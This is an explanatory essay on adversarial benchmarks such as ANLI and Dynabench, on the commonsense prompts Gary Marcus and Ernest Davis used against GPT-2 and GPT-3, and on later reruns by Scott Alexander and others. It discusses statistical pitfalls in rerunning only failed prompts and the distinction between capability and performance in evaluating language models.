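GPT-3 was not used to collect the questions, so the collection method did not guarantee it low scores. On round 2 it scored 35.4% with no examples in the prompt, 33.9% with one and 34.0% with several, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). It did better on round 3, where Brown and colleagues found that a few-shot prompt closed almost half the gap between chance and the best result at the time. These scores are evidence that GPT-3, prompted in this way, had little ability to answer such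 questions, but they were a poor guide to its ability on easier ones. On RTE, an older, non-adversarial NLI test, GPT-3 did about as well with a few examples as a fine-tuned BERT-Large.

Newer models score much higher, though not uniformly. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on ANLI and on 148 new questions. The new questions were written to avoid the best-known shortcuts and were based on text published after 1 September 2026.

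| Model | ANLI, average of three rounds | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned on ANLI and other NLI data | 56.1% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% | 97.3% |
| Grok 4.7 (first 400 ANLI questions per round) | 77.9% | 93.9% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is hardly better at inference than a fine-tuned model from 2019 if judged by ANLI alone, but it made about five mistakes on the new questions. The new questions are probably too easy, since Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only those where human labellers agreed with the intended answer. The ANLI scores may also be too low, because they used a single prompt for each task and switched off reasoning for every model that allowed it. But the two columns differ by up to 39 points for the same model and the same task, and most of that gap must come from the choice of questions.

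The higher ANLI scores are unlikely to come from leaked answers. *Lost in Inference* checked the training data of two models trained from scratch for the study and found no convincing sign that overlap with ANLI raised the scores.

### How other papers used the results

Bowman sampled papers that cited Nie and colleagues and found several that never mentioned how the questions were chosen. Talmor and colleagues (2020) cited the ANLI results for the claim that "LMs do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". Hidey and colleagues (2020) cited them as showing that numerical reasoning and lexical inference are difficult.

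A collection of errors can't support claims like these by itself. Nie and colleagues found that 38% of the round 1 questions they analysed involved numbers or quantities. This would suggest that BERT was bad with numbers only if numbers were less common in the attempts that failed to fool it, and the test set leaves those attempts out. The same reasoning applies to negation. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) hand-coded all three development sets by type of inference. This lets researchers compare models on each type, but it doesn't show how often a target model handles that type correctly in ordinary text.

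Bowman's most serious example involves filtering. Bender and colleagues (2021) described a form of it as careful manipulation of test data to remove spurious cues, and used the resulting low scores to argue that "no actual language understanding is taking place in LM-driven approaches". But the filtering method AFLite also removes questions that are easy for good reasons, so we can't infer from a large fall in the score what the model was relying on. Such a fall would suggest reliance on spurious cues if filtering removed nothing else.

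Supporters of adversarial testing sometimes read too much into the scores as well. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) took GPT-3's result on ANLI as evidence that models were still far from human performance on the task. They were very likely right about GPT-3, but the score can't measure how far it was from human performance.

### The case for adversarial tests

Dynabench is a website where people try to fool current models and other people check the results. Kiela and colleagues, including Robin Jia and Chris Potts, launched it because models were overtaking human scores on new benchmarks within a year or two while still failing on simple examples. They argued that when a system is in critical use, its worst-case performance matters more than its average performance.

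This argument is strong for a system such as a hate-speech filter, whose users try to get around it. Trained analysts spent four rounds trying to fool such a filter, and the researchers retrained it after each round. The final version scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models that HateCheck's creators had tested. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to what the analysts had written.

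ANLI gives more mixed support. Adding its data to RoBERTa's training raised accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, so the workers had exposed a real weakness that more training could reduce. On a similar test of negation, accuracy stayed at about 62%. Nie and colleagues say the new data produced record scores on ordinary benchmarks, but it raised RoBERTa's MultiNLI score only from 90.8% to 91.0%.

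Kiela and colleagues answered several objections in advance. If a test depends too heavily on one target model, researchers can use several models with different designs. If writers concentrate on the latest model's weaknesses, researchers can keep testing on the earlier rounds and on good conventional benchmarks. They called the objection about models that don't exist yet "a very valid criticism" and had no real solution to it, but they hoped that a varied group of good models would make roughly the mistakes that future models make. SWAG is a reason to be cautious about that hope, because its filter combined four kinds of classifier and BERT still overcame it almost at once.

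### Whether the rankings are fair

A test with misleading scores could still rank models correctly, which is often all researchers want from it. Bowman and Dahl doubted that adversarial tests could do this reliably. They observed that a developer's model can beat the target model by making either fewer errors or different ones. The developer could get different errors by avoiding training the model on the text used to train the target. In the example above, B could rise from 40% to 90% this way without answering any more questions correctly on the original test.

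Bowman and Dahl also objected that selecting questions the target model fails removes whatever it already does well. If the target handles passives perfectly, the test will contain no questions that depend on understanding them, and a new model that can't handle passives may lose no points for it. They wanted benchmarks to cover the full range of skills a task needs, and concluded that finding questions current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for that.

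Phang, Chen, Bowman and colleagues tested the rankings directly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They fine-tuned 18 models, used each one to filter four datasets with a version of AFLite, and ranked all 18 on every filtered set.

Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for all the models. Most scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. The rankings also changed a great deal depending on which model did the filtering. Almost every model fell in the rankings, usually by several places, when its own pretrained version had done the filtering, and none rose. Stronger filters also left more questions on which the original labellers had disagreed, as we would expect from Bowman's argument about careful human readers.

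Some of the disorder in the rankings is probably noise. When 18 models all score between 35% and 45%, a few questions can change their order. On two commonsense datasets, where scores stayed well above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher. The drop in a model's score on a test it was used to filter is harder to attribute to noise, because it appeared almost every time.

There is less evidence about tests written by people. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on ANLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored at about chance, only the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large, the target, scored well below chance. So ANLI was unfair to RoBERTa, but the strongest models still scored highest. Because only two of the 18 models had served as targets, Phang and colleagues did not draw a firm conclusion. They advised researchers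 to test a wide range of models and not to judge a dataset's difficulty by the model used to build it.

### What the two sides accept

By 2022 the disagreement was narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Bowman called adversarial collection "unfixably broken" for making benchmark tests, but in the same talk he said it was promising for collecting training data, analysing model behaviour, and comparing the robustness of a known set of models. Kiela and colleagues had already accepted that adversarial questions can be unnatural and that researchers should also test on ordinary data.

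They still disagreed about what should replace benchmarks that had become too easy. Bowman and Dahl wanted conventional tests with better questions and more careful labels, but these are expensive. As models approach perfect scores, it takes far more questions to tell them apart, and Bowman and Dahl estimated, on optimistic assumptions, that 500,000 NLI questions with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. Nie and colleagues' questions cost about a dollar each, roughly twice as much as SNLI's, but Kiela and colleagues hoped that they would stay useful for longer. In the 2022 talk, Bowman suggested a cheaper alternative, small tests that careful workers write and check by hand. He thought small tests could be enough because pretrained models no longer need a large training set for each benchmark.

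Bowman and Dahl also accepted adversarial competitions, in which people attack several systems and the organisers compare how hard each one is to fool. These competitions keep the most useful part of Dynabench. Every system faces its own attackers, and the organisers count its successes as well as its failures. ANLI's records already allow a rough comparison of this kind, since workers needed an average of 199 seconds to produce a confirmed error against BERT in round 1 and 355 seconds against RoBERTa in round 2.

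## Prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed, and later reruns

ANLI's records include the attempts that failed to fool the model, which people who test language models informally rarely record. In 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, published two sets of prompts that OpenAI's models had continued badly, and drew large conclusions from them. In June 2022 a blogger, and then Marcus and a colleague, tried the old prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. The blogger found that it no longer failed most of them, while Marcus and his colleague found hardly any progress. The two results are compatible because the blogger reran only prompts that the earlier models had failed.

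### Marcus's prompts for GPT-2

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020), Marcus used GPT-2 to test an idea he associates with the philosopher John Locke, that intelligence needs almost nothing besides learning and experience. Nativists, including Marcus, think people are born with a good deal of structure, such as a grammar or a basic grasp of objects. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million websites, with no built-in grammar or notion of space, time or objects. If it learned to understand language that way, that would be strong evidence for Locke's view.

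Marcus praised GPT-2 for writing fluently, staying on topic and handling typing errors, but he thought it had no idea what it was talking about. When his prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. He had posted a similar problem in October 2019, and Facebook's chief AI scientist had dismissed it as a quirk of numbers. So Marcus tried prompts about animals, objects, places and causes, and GPT-2 did badly on those too.

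GPT-2 could match famous cities to languages, continuing "I grew up in Rome" with fluent Italian. On five places that probably appear less often in its training text, it got one right. It gave the speaker from Mykonos "fluent Creole" and the one from Hamburg "fluent English". Its answers also changed between attempts. When the prompt asked for the language a man from Delphi, Greece, most likely spoke, GPT-2 gave Greek, then Latin, then "Coptic Arabic". It scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark Marcus had presented the month before.

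He concluded that GPT-2 had been a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis and that "so far it has failed". He wrote that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

The prompts are good evidence that GPT-2 was unreliable, but poor evidence about Locke's empiricism. Testing one model can show that 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of text are not enough. A researcher needs models of several sizes to show that no amount is enough, or even that more would help little. Marcus thought GPT-2 had already used so much data and computing power that its failure was strong evidence. Four months later, OpenAI described the far larger GPT-3.

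### Marcus and Davis on GPT-3

OpenAI did not give Marcus access to GPT-3. He and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote prompts, and a colleague who had access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran them in August 2020. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review, printed six failures. Three of them went like this:

- You absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice. You have a cold and can't smell it, you are very thirsty, and you drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead."
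- You left your clothes at the dry cleaner's yesterday and haven't picked them up. "Where are my clothes?" GPT-3 answered: "I have a lot of clothes."
- Your dining table is too wide for the living-room doorway, so you will have to do something. GPT-3 had you cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half.

The supplement *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) gives the full results. It lists 157 tests, made from about 80 prompts, nearly all run at two settings. One setting always produces the model's most probable continuation, and the other adds some randomness. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

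A success rate of 45% is far better than chance here, because the continuations were open-ended and random words would almost never have passed. The prompts were also chosen to be difficult. Marcus and Davis first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and threw out every prompt that the game continued sensibly, without recording how many they discarded. They call their own totals "essentially meaningless" and told researchers not to use the prompts as a benchmark.

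The supplement does very well by Bowman's rule for reporting failures. It names a model that was among the best of its day and explains that the prompts were meant to trip it up. The magazine article links to the full list but prints none of the successes, some of which were impressive. In one prompt, a hotel keeper gives a walker directions to a bridge and mentions that anyone who reaches Gloucester, the town with a huge Masonic lodge, has gone too far. The walker later daydreams, looks up and sees a lodge. GPT-3 continued the story by identifying the town as Gloucester and adding, "You've gone too far."

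Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 the cranberry juice story with four different additions. With randomness turned off, GPT-3 sent the drinker to hospital in the bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant versions, and had the drinker die in the grape juice version. Marcus and Davis marked the first three as successes and the last as a failure. But GPT-3 seems to have reacted in much the same way to four nearly identical stories, so the three successes are weak evidence that it knew what was poisonous.

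The article's explanation covers all four cases. "You are now dead", or something like it, often follows text about people who can't smell a drink and swallow it anyway. GPT-3 may also have had the relevant knowledge and been continuing an ominous story in an ominous way, since it called the same mixture safe in response to a multiple-choice question. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work.

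Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world". Their tests fully support this, because a model that predicts death from drinking grape juice is unreliable, however many other questions it gets right. They also wrote that GPT-3 had "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world. That was underclaiming, or at least went far beyond the evidence, because GPT-3 had produced reasonable continuations in 71 of 157 deliberately difficult tests.

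A third claim was that a hundred times more input data had helped "only a bit". They gave no GPT-2 scores on the same prompts, so they had not measured how much it helped. The figure is also wrong, because the hundredfold increase was in parameters. By their own numbers, GPT-3 trained on 450 gigabytes of text, about eleven times as much as GPT-2.

### Alexander's reruns

Scott Alexander's blog post *My Bet* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2022) described a cycle in which someone releases an impressive model, a critic (usually Marcus) finds simple things it can't do, and a bigger model then does them. To illustrate this, Alexander gave Marcus's exact prompts to the latest version of GPT-3.

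Alexander gave the new model nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed. It correctly counted three trophies and four cookies, identified Greek as the language of a speaker from Mykonos and German as that of one from Hamburg, and predicted that drinking a bottle of hydrochloric acid would be fatal. It got two prompts wrong, placing keys left in a pub in their owner's purse and a third of a litre of water in a broken bottle that had lost all of it. The other two answers were debatable, so Alexander put the score at between five and seven out of nine.

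One debatable answer was that a person who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, speaks fluent Spanish. Alexander defended it by arguing that Americans don't tell one another, in English, that they speak fluent English. The model had gone on to write as a proud Latina. When he asked instead for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, it answered English. His defence is fair, but it also casts doubt on right-looking answers, which may likewise just be plausible things for someone to write.

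He then tried the six failed prompts from the Technology Review article and scored the model at 4.5 out of 6. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, ran the same scenarios on a version called text-davinci-002 at about the same time.

| Prompt | Alexander's verdict | Davis and Marcus's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | right | flawed |
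| Table wider than the doorway | right | right |
| Lawyer whose only clean outfit is a bathing suit | half right | wrong |
| Jack, who already has a top | wrong | wrong on one wording, right on another |
| Clothes at the dry cleaner's | right | right |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | right | right |

They agreed about most of these prompts, and their disagreements were partly about how strictly to mark. The lawyer wore the bathing suit to court both times, with similar excuses, and Alexander gave half a mark for the model's remark that this would not normally be appropriate.

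Alexander worried that OpenAI might have added Marcus's prompts to the training data by hand, so he tried a similar new example alongside each one and found no sign of this. The check was sensible, but he did not list the extra examples or the model's answers.

The full title of his post claims that AI size solves such mistakes, but his second set of prompts can't show that. Marcus identifies the newer model as InstructGPT, the instruction-tuned GPT-3, which was no larger than the original. If the answers to the six prompts improved, instruction tuning is a more likely cause than size.

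### Why rerunning only the failures exaggerates progress

Alexander reran only prompts that the older models had got wrong. As Davis and Marcus pointed out, he could therefore detect improvement but not deterioration. More seriously, this method can make a model appear to have improved when it hasn't.

Suppose a model has an even chance of continuing each of 80 prompts correctly, and on the first run it gets about 40 right. A critic publishes the 40 failures. Someone reruns those 40 on the same model, and it gets about 20 of them right, so half of its failures seem to have been fixed. Rerunning the 40 successes would have produced about 20 failures, and the total correct would still be about 40 out of 80.

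The size of the illusion depends on how much the model's answers vary. If p is the chance of a right answer to a given prompt, and it is the same in both runs, then:

expected share of old failures that look fixed = sum of p × (1 − p) over all prompts / sum of (1 − p) over all prompts

When p is 0.5 for every prompt, the share is a half. When the model always gets some prompts right and always gets the others wrong, the share is zero, and rerunning only the failures does no harm.

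GPT-3's answers varied a great deal. The 2020 supplement shows that GPT-3 had succeeded on at least two of the six published failures when run at the other randomness setting. On one prompt, with some randomness added, it had the host take the table apart. On another, with no randomness, it had the cigarette butt get stuck in the lemonade glass, which Marcus and Davis accepted as a sensible reason not to stir with one. Both prompts are among the four that Alexander counted as clearly fixed, but GPT-3 could already continue them sensibly in August 2020.

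Alexander's result on the six prompts is weak evidence that GPT-3 had improved since 2020, because a model with an even chance on each would get at least four right about a third of the time. His result on the nine GPT-2 prompts is much stronger evidence that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2. If GPT-2's chance on each was about one in five, as its 20.6% on Marcus's benchmark suggests, it would get five or more right only about 2% of the time. Marcus did not dispute that GPT-3 was better.

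### The rerun of all 80 prompts

Davis and Marcus avoided the flaw by rerunning the whole collection, including the earlier successes. They removed duplicates, corrected a few misspellings and ran 80 prompts once each. The model succeeded on 40 (50%), failed on 32 (40%) and gave flawed answers to 8 (10%). The success rate in 2020 was 45%.

The newer version got some prompts wrong that GPT-3 had answered correctly in 2020. In one, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 had counted seven frogs, and the newer version counted five. In another, GPT-3 had a walker realize at both settings that they had gone past a bridge, but the newer version had the walker reach Gloucester and be advised to keep going north. Davis and Marcus observed that developers try to raise average scores, and that nothing in their training methods guarantees that a new version will keep every ability of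 the old one.

This is a much better test than Alexander's, but it can't show that GPT-3 had stopped improving. With 80 prompts and one answer to each, chance alone will typically move the score by five or six points, which is as large as the change they found. The real change could have been anything from a small loss to a gain of well over ten points. Their objection to Alexander's fixes also applies to the regressions. If a model is right half the time on every prompt, half of its old successes will fail on a second run. The model was set to answer with some randomness, so one wrong count of frogs doesn't show that it had lost the ability to count them.

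Davis and Marcus's marking may also have hidden some progress. In 2020 they did not penalise GPT-3 for repeating the prompt, since repetition doesn't show a failure of understanding. In 2022 they marked an answer about a theatre seat as flawed although it did little wrong besides repeating the prompt. The newer model also tended to write long answers, and one mistake anywhere could turn a success into a failure. In one story, a family has to give away a dog because their daughter Katie is allergic to it. The model had a friend adopt the dog, as Davis and Marcus wanted, but then made the dog and Katie best friends. They marked the answer a failure, commenting that it had been "doing great" until then.

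Other answers were marked generously. One prompt tests whether GPT-3 can keep track of who knows what. In the story, a child named Alexander points out a cat to Chloe. The original GPT-3 continued that Chloe was not aware he had seen it. The 2022 version wrote that Chloe wasn't looking where she was going and stepped in a puddle, which was marked as a pass although it had nothing to do with what Chloe knew.

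### Particular prompts and general weaknesses

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), a reply to Alexander, Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given prompt correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he saw "zero qualitative change". He cared about whether the same general kinds of failure would recur, not whether the exact prompts he and Davis had tested would still trigger them. He named six weaknesses: biological reasoning, physical reasoning, social reasoning, practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. He asked whether anyone would seriously claim that the newer models had solved any of them.

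A developer can fix a model's answer to one prompt about grape juice without improving its ability to judge what is safe to drink. Marcus's evidence was rough because he and Davis depended on other people's access to the model and could develop only "a pretty good hunch" from about 150 tests.

New failures were easy to find. After others reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's answers, Davis tried the phrase with a question about when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, and GPT-3 failed on the first attempt. It answered that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the cow would be alive again in nine months. Davis (2022) collected more cases of this kind in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* and described them as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He left out about ten runs in which GPT-3 continued the Chloe story correctly.

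Marcus set no level of performance at which a weakness would count as gone. If one failure in physical reasoning is enough to show that the weakness persists, a model could improve for decades without refuting the claim. He allowed that it might take three paragraphs to break GPT-4 where one had been enough before, but he would still have treated that as the same failure. Yet if it takes a much harder prompt to produce an error, the model's ability has improved a lot. One of the six weaknesses he listed had already shrunk by his own account, since he and Davis reported that the 2022 model was "much less apt" to wander off the subject.

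People also used "qualitative" in different senses. In *GPT 3*, the writer Gwern calls the model "qualitatively different" from GPT-2 because it could pick up new tasks from an instruction or a few examples in the prompt. Marcus meant that it still had no internal model of how the world works. Both could be true of the same system, but only Gwern's description refers to something anyone could observe directly.

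Alexander granted that people may have a kind of intelligence that no GPT model will ever have. He compared the case to ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. A programmer could fix every fault that someone complained of and still not make ELIZA intelligent. But he argued that if this kind of intelligence exists, Marcus's examples did not show that GPT models lacked it, because later models got them right.

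That argument is sound where a later model really fixed the failure, as happened with most of the GPT-2 prompts. Marcus had presented wrong cookie totals as a sign that learning from text had failed, but a later system that also learned from text got the total right. The argument is much weaker for the GPT-3 prompts, because Alexander could not tell whether the later correct answers came from a real improvement or from chance.

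### GPT-4 and later models

In *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*, a 2023 LessWrong post, the poster gave GPT-4 all fifteen prompts from Alexander's article and reported fifteen correct answers. Because the prompts were all earlier failures, some improvement was to be expected by chance. But luck is unlikely to explain the full result, since a model with a three-in-four chance on each prompt would get all fifteen right only about once in 75 attempts. The poster first asked GPT-4 for short, concise answers, an instruction the earlier models had not received.

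By then the prompts were famous, and one commenter strongly suspected that OpenAI had included them in the training data. Another replied that the published articles contained GPT-3's bad answers, not good ones, so training on them should not have helped much. A third reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well, a small check that counts against memorisation. Another commenter argued that if Marcus is right that whole classes of problem will stay hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark from those problems on which models continue to do poorly.

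In *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, Marcus (2023) judged GPT-4 much as he had judged GPT-3. He called it clearly better than its predecessors but "only quantitatively better", with much the same limits.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the full 80 prompts on GPT-4 or anything newer. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments*, which runs to July 2025, lists no such rerun after June 2022. It includes an October 2024 retest of his mathematics and science problems, and a passage quoted by a reader of Marcus's newsletter describes OpenAI's o1-preview as "very much stronger" on them than GPT-4 had been. Running the 80 commonsense prompts ten times each on a current model would cost little and would separate lasting failures from unlucky answers.

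By January 2025, Davis and Marcus had conceded in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later* that recent models no longer make GPT-3's specific mistakes, but they argued that the models still lack a robust understanding of the world. Their examples include a 2024 model's answer that seemed to imply an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth. This is impossible because the far side always faces away from the Earth.

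The eclipse example is the best support for Marcus's distinction between strings and phenomena. The 2020 collection has four prompts about an astronaut on the Moon during an eclipse, two of them set on the far side. GPT-3 failed all four at both settings in 2020, and the newer version failed all four in 2022. The 2024 error came from a different question about the same geometry. Failures that recur across wordings and over four years are much better evidence of a real weakness than "You are now dead", though they concern only the narrow skill of working out what is visible from somewhere else.

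Marcus did not always test the best model available. In February 2025 he published mistakes that ChatGPT had made in tables of states and provinces, including missing states. Benjamin Todd (2025), in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, noticed that Marcus had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o. Todd put the questions to o1, which cost $20 a month, and saw none of the same mistakes, although he tried one question on American states instead of Canadian provinces. Todd, too, had rerun only failures, and he expected that some errors remained. But he was right in his main complaint, that Marcus had drawn a conclusion about AI's prospects from a nine-month-old model that lacked the training in step-by-step reasoning behind most of the recent progress.

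Marcus has changed his tone about the newest models more than his theory. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments. The test's organisers reported that the model wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of each environment, recording positions, lengths and what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and found it "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He still saw the ability's robustness as the key question.

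Whether Astra vindicates Marcus depends on how it produces those descriptions. In 2022 he wrote that language models would stay weak at understanding the physical world unless someone combined them with symbolic systems. If OpenAI built a symbolic system into Astra, he was right about what was missing. If Astra learned to write the descriptions through further training of a language model, then training supplied what he had said symbolic systems would have to add. Marcus complains in the same post that little is known about how Astra works.

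## When a failed prompt shows a missing ability

In Marcus and Davis's juice example, GPT-3 predicted that drinking a mixture would be fatal, although it called the same mixture safe when given a multiple-choice question. Marcus and Davis treated the prediction of death as the more revealing answer, but an admirer of GPT-3 could just as easily point to the other one. Who is right depends on what it means to say that a model can do something it often fails to do.

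### Capability and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they actually say and understand. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" but slips and says "I swimmed yesterday". Most people get lost in a sentence like "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped" because they run out of working memory. But extra memory wouldn't help an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, because that speaker doesn't know the language.

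Psychologists can sometimes tell these kinds of failure apart by changing the test. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when researchers put on a puppet show for them, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They do expect things to fall, and probably drop toys because they can't control their hands very well.

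Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, wanted researchers to give machines the same consideration. One image-recognition program labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle". The label is less absurd than it looks, because the program had to choose from a fixed list. People given a similarly restricted choice by Firestone and a colleague picked the program's label more often than chance.

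Chomsky's definition refers to knowledge, and people dispute whether a machine can know anything. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, therefore define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. AI researchers usually call this capability. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models apply the distinction in only one direction, doubting that a good score shows ability, as the shortcut critics did, but accepting a bad score as proof of inability. They suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish to stop people treating chatbots as human, much as Bowman blamed underclaiming on the fight against hype.

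They describe three ways a capable model can fail. The task may demand something besides the ability being tested, such as understanding an oddly phrased instruction. The model may not get enough computation, as when it has to answer at once instead of writing out its steps. Or one process inside the network may interfere with another. For example, small networks trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used with clocks, can learn a general method and still give wrong answers for a while because answers they memorised earlier interfere with it.

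The weak point in this account is the phrase "ideal conditions". Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models similar puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, and scores fell. Webb's team replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible, but a critic could answer that coping with an unfamiliar order is what separates reasoning by analogy from knowing the English alphabet. A researcher could test the team's explanation by numbering the letters in the prompt and seeing whether scores recover.

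The well-known trouble models have counting the r's in "strawberry" is a clearer case. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that a model receives the word as a few chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters. They compare this to a problem of perception. We can therefore infer little from the failure about whether the model can reason, though it is still good evidence that the model can't be trusted to count letters.

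### Gwern's principle

While experimenting with GPT-3 in 2020, Gwern summed up the defence of the model in the maxim that sampling (having the model produce text) can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. On this view, a particular prompt can fail without showing that the model lacks the knowledge, because another prompt may work. Gwern compared GPT-3 to a child taking an IQ test, who is unlikely to do well by accident but can easily do badly if bored, frightened or confused by the language.

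There was good evidence that a failed prompt did not always mean GPT-3 lacked an ability. OpenAI's researchers got results no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but better prompts raised accuracy above 70%. Arithmetic improved a great deal when people put commas in long numbers, because GPT-3 then received the digits in more convenient chunks. More examples did not always help, and in French-to-English translation, OpenAI's ten-example prompt did worse than a bare "French:" followed by "English:".

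The first half of the maxim is too generous, however, because a model can be right by luck. If a guess has probability g of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − g)^n

Five random guesses at a yes-or-no question have a 97% chance of including at least one correct answer. One AI Dungeon player asked about twenty times how many cookies there are on four plates with two cookies each, and finally got the right number in the answer "There are 4 cookies, so the answer is 8." It would be odd to call this proof of knowledge.

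The second half is true as logic, since nobody can try every prompt, but it is misleading as advice. A failure can be evidence without being proof. Suppose that a model with the ability would succeed on any one attempt with probability s, and that a model without it would never succeed. After n independent failures:

odds that the model has the ability = earlier odds × (1 − s)^n

If s is 30% and the odds were even to begin with, ten independent failures reduce the probability that the model has the ability to about 3%. If the prompts are so poor that s is only 2%, the same ten failures reduce it only from 50% to 45%. Ten rewordings that share a defect are not independent, so their failures provide little more evidence than one.

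This explains why Gwern asked critics to try several strategies, check the sampling settings and look at where an answer starts to go wrong. A critic who does all this and still gets failures has learned a good deal. Without some limit, though, no claim of ability could be refuted under the maxim, because a defender can always blame a prompt that nobody has tried. Marcus's position had the opposite fault, since he never said how much success would count against his claim of a general weakness.

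Gwern did not always take the maxim that far. One experiment tested GPT-3 on parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Instead of sampling answers, Gwern read off the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two answers. They stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many worked examples the prompt contained, and Gwern took this to mean that GPT-3 was learning nothing from the examples. That inference is sensible, because a model that had partly learned the rule would probably have shifted the odds a little, even if its sampled answers still looked random.

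### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

In a 2022 essay for The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described nine questions that he and his colleague David Bender put to GPT-3. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt, GPT-3 answered October 2016. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a typical cumulonimbus cloud contains around 1,000 pieces of sound. When they asked why the number of Obama's friends isn't prime, it answered that Obama himself "is not a prime number".

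Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless". He argued that GPT-3 has no concepts, only a huge store of absorbed text, and that when the store contains nothing relevant, the model babbles and can't tell that it is babbling. He thought most people never notice because they ask questions whose answers are already in publicly available text.

A LessWrong user called rictic suspected that GPT-3 could tell sense from nonsense but that ordinary prompts didn't call for it to point out the difference. Lists of questions and answers rarely include a question about what fried eggs eat, and when one does, the writer is probably joking. So rictic instructed GPT-3 at the start of the prompt to answer nonsense with "yo be real" and real questions normally, then flipped a coin to decide which kind to ask each time. GPT-3 gave ordinary answers to the ordinary questions and "yo be real" to Hofstadter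 and Bender's nonsense questions. This was rictic's only attempt, and rictic published it in full.

Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating common questions from unusual ones, and tested this with questions that were odd but meaningful. He also thought the prompt was unfair, because "yo be real" is a natural reply to any question that nobody could be expected to answer. His own prompt also allowed "I don't know" and included an example of each kind of reply.

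GPT-3 still said "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many Muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It said "I don't know" when asked whether Homer quotes the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*, or whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. When it gave an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. It correctly predicted a solar eclipse in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but wrongly predicted another for the day before.

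Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable", and he noted that his sample was very small. His conclusion seems right, and it counts against both of the earlier claims. GPT-3 had some information about which questions made sense, so "clueless" was too strong, but it did not distinguish sensible questions from nonsensical ones as a person would.

Another reader objected that rictic's prompt had made the problem far easier. Before seeing a question, anyone starts with some expectation of how likely it is to be nonsense, and the evidence in the question has to overcome that expectation:

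new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

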